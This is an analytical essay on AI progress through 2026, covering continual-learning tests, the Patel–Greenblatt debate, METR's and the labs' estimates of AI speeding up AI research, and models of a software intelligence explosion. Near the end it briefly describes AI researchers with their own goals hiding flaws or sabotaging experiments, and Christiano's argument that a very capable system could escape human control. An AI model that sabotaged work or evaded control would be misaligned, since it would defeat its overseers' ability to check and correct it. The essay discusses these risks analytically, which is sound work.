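In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer, so remembering what the labels mean helps. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database and part of that knowledge becomes wrong. Models often held on to mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

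| Kind of memory | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves short notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
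| Notepad kept by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record beats systems designed to manage memory. Their figures support the slightly weaker claim that elaborate memory systems have so far added no benefit over the full record, on sequences short enough for most of it to fit in the model's context window. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full record on gain, and both results have margins of error of six points or more. A real job lasts longer than these sequences, so keeping everything may not be possible.

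The learning was also uneven. Claude Code, an everyday programming tool, achieved 65% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting. The top-ranked system learned almost nothing at poker, in an unfamiliar codebase or from a series of disease studies. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and none of the methods tested updates the weights, so these results can't rule out the more ambitious remedies.

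*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tested newer models on more realistic office work. Each of its 120 tasks is a chain of five assignments in one job, such as maintaining a chip design, and the agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished the whole chain in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try.

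The 23.3% result doesn't show that AI can't learn on the job. A system that learned nothing but passed each assignment three times in four would finish all five about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). The later assignments also have longer checklists, which could hide some learning. To find out what memory contributed, the testers would have to run the same agent again with its memory wiped before each task. The paper proposes this comparison but doesn't report one.

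The exam does give some support to people who expect progress from engineering. Six models each ran inside two agent programs, which manage memory, tools and files. With feedback, the models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The weights were identical, so the whole 11-point difference came from the software around the models, although memory may explain only part of it.

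### Greenblatt and Patel, August 2026

Patel and Greenblatt returned to the subject in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Patel argued that AI gets good at things by practising them. Models became excellent programmers after companies spent years collecting expert examples and building practice environments for code. He could not see where equivalent examples and environments would come from for running a chip factory or getting a bill through Congress.

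Greenblatt's answer was to train AI in the skill of learning. A developer would build a huge variety of practice environments in which the AI doesn't know the situation, has limited resources and must quickly work out what succeeds. The AI would become very good at picking up context. It could then start work at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC without ever having seen the company's methods, and would learn the job there through something like a scaled-up version of in-context learning.

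Patel objected that very clever people are often ineffective in fields they don't know. He said a brilliant new graduate put in charge of nuclear talks with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt asked how long the graduate had been given to learn. He thinks most fields are fairly shallow, and that a strong generalist would do well in them with some time to practise and ask questions.

His best evidence was about codebases. In an hour, he said, a leading model can understand a large codebase about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks, while models from early 2025 could match a person with perhaps a day's experience. The leading model's understanding then levels off below that of someone with two years on the project.

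Those are rough guesses, but they can be extrapolated to a date. Going from one working day to 15 in about 18 months is four doublings, or one every four and a half months. At that rate, reaching two years, or about 500 working days, would take five more doublings, until the middle of 2028. The levelling off is a reason for caution, though, because it matches Patel's 2025 complaint that the model learns fast at first and then stops, while the employee keeps learning.

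Patel and Greenblatt agreed that the crux was whether skill at getting up to speed in settings where results can be checked would transfer to other work. Patel's examples were persuading a president and making Google more profitable this quarter, neither of which fits in a practice environment. Greenblatt expected reasonable transfer, helped by some training on real outcomes, and noted that models had improved a great deal since GPT-4 even in areas that are hard to check. He also thought the world could change radically without that transfer, if AI were good enough at research, chip design and robotics.

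They also disagreed about what drove past progress. Patel took the large sums that AI companies pay for expert data as a sign that the data drives progress. Greenblatt guessed that the companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power, and that losing the last two doublings of expert data would have made little difference to AI's research ability. Patel replied that oil is only a small share of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that spending shares can't settle the matter. An experiment could come closer by comparing a model trained with the latest methods and little expert data to one trained with 2024's methods and a lot of it.

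Greenblatt's dates partly allow for Patel's concern. He expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, but not to beat people at learning and doing any job until about 2033.

### Where the answer might come from

Some researchers think human-like learning needs a breakthrough that nobody can date. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A month earlier Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, had said that AGI was a decade away. Willison's *AGI is still a decade away* quotes Karpathy's standard for an agent, which is something like an employee or intern you would hire. The breakthrough could still come soon. Byrnes also thinks current methods lack something basic, but he expects that the missing algorithm, once found, could run on a gaming computer.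 This group should change its mind if an agent built from today's methods improved over six months in a real job about as much as a new hire does.

Others expect steady engineering to be enough. The LessWrong post takes this view, naming replay, learned models of the world and larger networks as the likely ingredients. This view need not imply a short timeline. In late 2025 Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Gains on tests like Asawa and colleagues' would help show whether engineering is enough. If new models score much higher from a fresh start but still achieve only a quarter of the remaining possible improvement, engineering isn't solving this problem. If that share rises towards 60 or 70% on sequences that last for months, the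 case that a breakthrough is missing becomes much weaker.

AI companies are also trying to avoid the problem by training models on each job in advance. This can be economical because a company pays for the training once and can then sell the skill millions of times. Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model a task that takes a million office workers an hour a week. At $50 an hour, their time on the task costs $50 million a week, so the training could pay for itself within two days. If only 20 people at one firm do the task, their time on it costs $52,000 a year, and the training would take about 190 years to pay for itself.

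*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces a dilemma Patel raised about this strategy. If models will soon learn on the job, teaching them every skill beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. The companies can accept that and still make a great deal of money from common tasks in the meantime. How well the strategy works depends on how much of a typical job resembles the 20-person task. Firms' records could show this. If firms can replace whole roles with an unmodified model, workers' private context mattered less than Patel thought, but if they automate many tasks and still keep the workers, it mattered about as much as he said.

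The remaining possibility is that automated researchers find the answer, as Kokotajlo argued in 2025. An AI doesn't need to learn like a person to do good research on learning, provided it can tell whether an idea works. Patel has since accepted much of this argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, but he suggests tests that automated researchers could work towards, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

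Epoch AI already runs a test of this kind, in which a model plays a card-based game eight times to learn and twice for a score. It also compares models with versions that lack part of the learning set-up, though since September 2026 it has analysed those comparisons internally instead of publishing them as interactive charts. If AI did most AI research and a year later models still learned no more from eight games than they do now, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt would have good reason to forecast later dates. If models began to learn much more from those games soon after AI research was automated, the main reason Patel gave for 2032 would no longer hold.

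## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI might solve problems such as continual learning by doing the research itself, so it helps to know how much it contributes to research now. AI companies and evaluators published many figures on this in 2026. At Anthropic, Claude leads 26% of research and development, staff produce eight times as much code per person and feel 12 times as productive, and models improve about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, so they could all be true.

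### Four quantities

Coding gets faster when a program that used to take ten hours to write takes two. Researcher uplift is the factor by which a researcher's useful output increases, so it is 2 when a week of work produces as much as two weeks did before. The overall pace of progress doubles when a company's models improve as much in six months as they used to in a year. The share of work that AI does can rise without any of these gains, for example if AI writes hundreds of unneeded reports.

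Faster coding has a limited effect on the overall pace because coding is only part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time, and deciding what to test and making sense of the results take up the other half. If every project needs both, and AI makes coding s times faster, the researcher's output rises by a factor of

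1 / (0.5/s + 0.5)

Even if coding took no time at all, output would only double.

Experiments also need compute, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of progress is roughly proportional to researchers' speed to the power 0.55, times compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, if researchers work twice as fast with the same compute, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

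| Coding speed-up | Researcher uplift | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 1.46 times |

The exponent of 0.55 is a rough guess, and the result depends heavily on it. To double the overall pace, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive with an exponent of 0.55, but eight times as productive with an exponent of one third.

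### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this might imply about how much AI increases researchers' productivity.

The strict bottleneck above can't explain that figure. If every project needed the same mix of code and other work as before, researchers could finish at most twice as many projects, so they would write at most twice as much code. So either researchers can partly replace other work with code, for instance by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

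Kwa's simplest model allows some replacement. It is a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard tool in economics:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, and uplift stayed between 2.7 and 2.9. If code is a poor replacement, AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce that much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, a speed-up of about five times is enough, because researchers now spend most of their time coding.

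The weak point is the value of the new code. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, AI-assisted changes contained an estimated 1.83 times as many lines as changes made without AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might have very little value. The table applies the same formulas to each assumption.

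| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| It takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| It takes 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the code is worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's own central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, not counting any help with reading, planning or analysis. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusions. Anthropic had said in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. This doesn't contradict Kwa's estimate, because an uplift of 2.5 would raise the overall pace by a factor of only about 1.7.

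### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, attempts to measure from inside the company how fast the models themselves are improving, which code counts can't show.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's team spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

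Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x wouldn't have surprised them. Scripps News left out the restriction to well-specified tasks in the summary line of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

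Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

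The choice of starting date used to matter even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reproduces Anthropic's own estimates from the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. The index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. Results from newer internal models have since made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump at Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

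METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have inflated the factor of two. That would fit nostalgebraist's view that part of the acceleration is Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

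METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that testing a single idea used to take a day or two of coding, which put people off some experiments, and that they now test many more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

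If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula then requires a researcher uplift of about 2.9, very close to the result of Kwa's model when the code figure is taken at face value. The agreement could be a coincidence, though, since the code figure covers the spring and METR's covers October. If the pace has instead risen by a factor of 1.4, with the same share due to AI, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3 and the uplift is about 1.7.

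Readers can't do much more to check the estimate. METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove information that could help other developers speed up. The redactions include intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The visible index data are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, so anyone who accepts the factor of two is relying largely on METR's judgement.

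There are some reasons to trust METR's work. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

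METR also reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. The acceleration so far has come mostly from people working with AI, so it is still unclear whether automated research could sustain itself.

### The companies' own figures

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says those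 models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In September, Anthropic began to publish how much of its research and development AI performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces this measure, along with others on oversight and compute. Claude "led" more than 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but it doesn't directly measure the speed-up. If people still led as much work as before and all work were equally valuable, total output would be about 1.35 times what it was (1/0.74). The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads mostly work that wasn't worth doing before. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that all such shares ignore how AI changes what work a company does.

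Surveys of staff are even harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee could honestly report a twelvefold gain on the tasks they now give to Claude while the rest of their week goes no faster. Employees could also be mistaken, as developers in METR's 2025 trial were about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks for basic facts about a fourfold productivity figure, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it.

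OpenAI's figures mostly measure AI use. Among its researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. That is almost three doublings in about three months, which matches Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top figure was $23,000 a day by November. These sums show that OpenAI thinks agents are worth a great deal of computing power, but spending could rise just as fast if each extra dollar bought less and less research.

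OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the figure counts how long agents run, in units of eight hours. An agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds to the total. Fortune (2026) instead described the figure as more than three days of "research output".

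In *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post with these figures, OpenAI warns that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from matching them. OpenAI also announces that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents working without help had more modest results, completing 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in OpenAI's November update.

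### Mathematics as a preview

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that he now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. He also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He bases these forecasts partly on how fast AI has progressed in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

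Patel credits these results to extreme persistence and an ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields, and he thinks AI research rewards the same strengths. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Several of the researchers who introduced it in 2017 had already recognised the value of attention, a mechanism that passes information across long stretches of text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that knew the whole literature might have done so, although the example relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2015 knew which of the many possible combinations would work.

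Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, points out that proof is only part of mathematics. AI has started to automate proof, but Ord sees "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or discover important new fields. If AI research depends on that kind of insight, success with well-posed problems is weak evidence of when AI could take over the research.

Patel accepts Ord's description but argues that AI research needs this ability much less. Mathematicians often care about a conjecture because trying to prove it might produce new theory. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains better models, and it can use the method even if nobody understands why it works. This answers the worry about deep theory well, but a company still has to decide which experiments to use its compute on, and that also requires asking the right questions.

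Those decisions matter because checking an idea takes far more time and compute in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can usually check a formal proof quickly, and the result is final. A company has to train a model with a new training method to check whether it works. Small models take little compute to train, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. As Brinsa notes, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up can still wait for a training run.

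Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 ideas would improve a large model. Nine of the good ideas pass a small-scale test, but so do 10% of the 990 bad ones, so only nine of the 108 ideas that pass are good. A company that can afford to test 20 of those 108 at large scale will find one or two improvements.

If AI produces ten times as many ideas of the same quality, ten times as many pass, but still only one in 12 of those is good, so the same 20 tests will again find one or two. If AI instead becomes a better judge and cuts the false passes from 10% to 1%, only about 19 ideas pass, and the company can test them all and find all nine good ones. Real tests give scores rather than a pass or fail, so more ideas would help somewhat by letting the company pick the highest scorers. Even so, judgement matters much more here than in a search for proofs, where the checker rejects every wrong answer using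 almost no compute.

A lot of AI research still takes little effort to check, like the script that participants sped up in METR's pilot, and many small gains add up. Patel's argument is strongest for this work. METR's estimate comes mostly from similar tasks, since much of the evidence involves clear answers, as Lorica (2026) observes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Ease of checking doesn't explain everything, however. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Yet engineers can test inference code fairly easily for speed and correct output.

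AI companies could test Patel's comparison with data they probably already have. Among ideas that did well in small experiments, they could compare how often AI's choices and their best researchers' choices still helped at large scale. If AI's choices helped as often, the need for large training runs would be a much weaker objection to Patel's forecast. If they helped much less often, most of the extra ideas would only lengthen the queue for large training runs.

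## Whether automated research would feed on itself

METR's estimate is for people working with AI. If AI did all the research, every improvement in AI would also improve the researchers, and progress might keep accelerating through better software alone, without more people and with roughly fixed computing hardware. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Whether it would happen depends largely on how fast ideas get harder to find and how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

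### A model with one input

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Its growth rate depends on research effort, E:

growth rate of S = c × E^λ / S^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only about 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises.

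While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AIs do it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. Economists usually report the ratio r = λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1.

As an illustration, suppose software has been tripling every year, and full automation immediately makes progress five times faster. With λ at 0.6, the first year would go like this:

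| r | β | Improvement in software after a year | Equivalent years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 55-fold | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 243-fold | 5 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | About 2,900-fold | 7.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | Infinite after 11 months | Infinite |

Software can't improve infinitely, so the last row means only that the model breaks down before the year ends. In the first row, more than three years of progress still happen in one year, even though r is below 1, which is often taken to mean that nothing dramatic happens. The pace starts high and fades slowly, so the size of the initial jump matters as much as r.

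In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden treat the initial jump, the distance to the ultimate limits of software, and r as separate uncertain quantities. They give about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would fit into one year. In the toy model above, that requires an r of about 1.3.

### Estimates of r

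If software has grown at a steady rate, E^λ must have grown as fast as S^β, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. An r of 1 means that software doubled each time research effort doubled.

Writing for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by using the number of published papers as a measure of effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) instead used staff numbers at AI companies. Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates, including a range from Eth and Davidson at Forethought and a figure for computer chess from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

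| Estimate | What it measures | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

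Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The one language-model range that excludes 1 is also one of the easiest to doubt, because counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

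The second method uses OpenAI's growth instead of a count of papers. After the release of ChatGPT, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting compute at two-thirds and staff at one-third gives growth in research inputs of about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency for language models roughly tripled each year, so r is about 0.96, half the estimate from the paper count. This method may understate r because it ignores academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI.

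Tadepalli's figure depends on the same choice. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by staff growth of about 2.4-fold, and leaves out the compute researchers used for experiments. Counting compute as Ho and Whitfill do would lower the figure from 1.07 to about 0.8. Whether r is above or below the threshold therefore depends on whether past progress came from more people or more chips.

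The simple model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

Tadepalli therefore splits the condition in two. AI has to become cheaper to run on the research tasks it can already do, and take over the remaining tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. Estimating the second part from METR's time horizons gives a return of 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too noisy and come from past AI development. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.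 None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

### Adding compute

AI research also requires experiments, and experiments require chips. Economists describe the trade-off between two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With compute K and research labour L, both set to 1 at the start and equally important, research input is

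F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of compute indefinitely. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and scarce compute eventually limits research progress.

Suppose compute stays fixed and AI supplies unlimited labour. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the labour term shrinks to zero as L grows. Research input F then approaches (½)^(−1) = 2, so it can at most double, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they are. If σ is about 0.83, then ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is (½)^(−5), or 32 times the starting input.

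| Elasticity σ | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Greenblatt's formula for the pace of progress is a version of the bottom row with slightly different weights. The last three rows are close together at ten times the labour, so it is hard to tell them apart using early data on AI-assisted research, but they diverge enormously later.

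The ceilings also depend on the starting weights. If compute starts with two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 32 to about 8 at 0.83.

Any ceiling on research input rules out a lasting explosion in this model. Once research input stops growing, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(−β), so it falls as long as ideas get harder to find. When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but extra labour counts for less. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute, r must be multiplied by one-third, which brings all of their central estimates below 1.

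### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling using an elasticity of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings from about 2 to 100, and the estimates are based on much smaller changes in inputs than an explosion would involve. Davidson guesses that the elasticity for AI research is between 0.83 and 1. If so, compute would hardly limit progress early on but could well stop it after software had improved by a few orders of magnitude.

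In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI companies directly. They collected data on wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers in that period, so a company that could easily replace researchers with compute should have bought much more compute per researcher. The companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1.

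But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may be too small to reveal much about a model from 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, whose input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, and companies kept paying for them. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

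The version based on near-frontier experiments seems closer to how AI research works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, so the estimate is weak evidence of how companies adjust that number. The ratio is also doubtful, because the report put research at a third of training compute, whereas Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to things other than final training runs. Neither version of the estimate should change a forecast much.

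### Could cleverer researchers need fewer experiments?

Better software alone doesn't relieve the shortage of frontier experiments. If a new algorithm halves the compute an experiment needs, developers will probably use it to train a larger model, and the next experiment will have to be larger too. AI researchers would have to learn more from each experiment, for instance by using a run a thousandth of the full size to predict the results of the full run. Skill at such predictions could determine whether an intelligence explosion occurs if it keeps improving as AI improves, though in Whitfill and Wu's model a fixed level of skill has no effect.

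One reply to Davidson's post described a company with OpenAI's computers but a staff whose brains run ten times slower, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median. It would surely progress much more slowly. If research talent matters that much below today's level, it would be a strange coincidence for it to stop mattering just above that level. Davidson considered this the best argument against a bottleneck on frontier experiments, but pointed out that the slow staff would have more compute than they could use, while real researchers constantly ask for more.

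Some delays do not depend on the amount of compute. A training run takes weeks, and some discoveries have to come one after another. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many Alec Radfords could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Davidson accepts that this would slow research down but doubts that it sets a low ceiling, since no other science has reached a point where more research effort was useless. His argument is reasonable, but no other science has multiplied its researchers a thousandfold in a year.

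### Returns that run out

Even if AI is excellent at some parts of AI research, progress may stall because of the others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some processes also have a natural limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most become twice as fast.

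New algorithms may pay off only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which training compute caps the gains from better algorithms, so that AI research eventually stops helping until the company gets more chips. They also offer the counterargument that developers have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with a fixed amount of compute, because they have been multiplying their compute for years. A company with millions of AI researchers and no new chips would look for such algorithms.

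In spring 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicted that AI would become reliable at many tasks without becoming intelligent enough to transform whole fields. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 is strong evidence against the second part of that prediction. The post also argued that an AI that writes software far better than people would still be constrained by the same underlying systems, and this objection has held up better.

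### Data from the world

Automated researchers in a data centre can improve whatever they can measure there. In a November 2026 exchange that Patel published, Cindy Wu objected that choosing the measure is most of the work of building AGI, because someone has to create the data and practice environments that a good measure requires.

Patel answered that some measures, such as pretraining loss, are hard to game and reflect general progress. He also described a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. AI researchers do this work without expertise in any other field, so automated researchers could presumably do it too.

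This answer is good for pretraining but weaker for jobs that depend on tacit knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could grow explosively while broad ones improve slowly. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks the gap would not protect anyone for long. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it, partly because it would be good at learning from experience once it got out. His argument depends on whether a general skill of learning carries over from practice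 environments to the world, which Patel and Greenblatt disagreed about in August.

### Trust in AI researchers

A company might also be unable to use its AI researchers at full speed because it can't trust them. An AI with goals of its own could hide flaws in its work or sabotage an experiment, so people would have to check the results. If checking takes 5% of the labour in a research project and only people can do it, the company can finish at most 20 times as many projects, however fast the AIs are.

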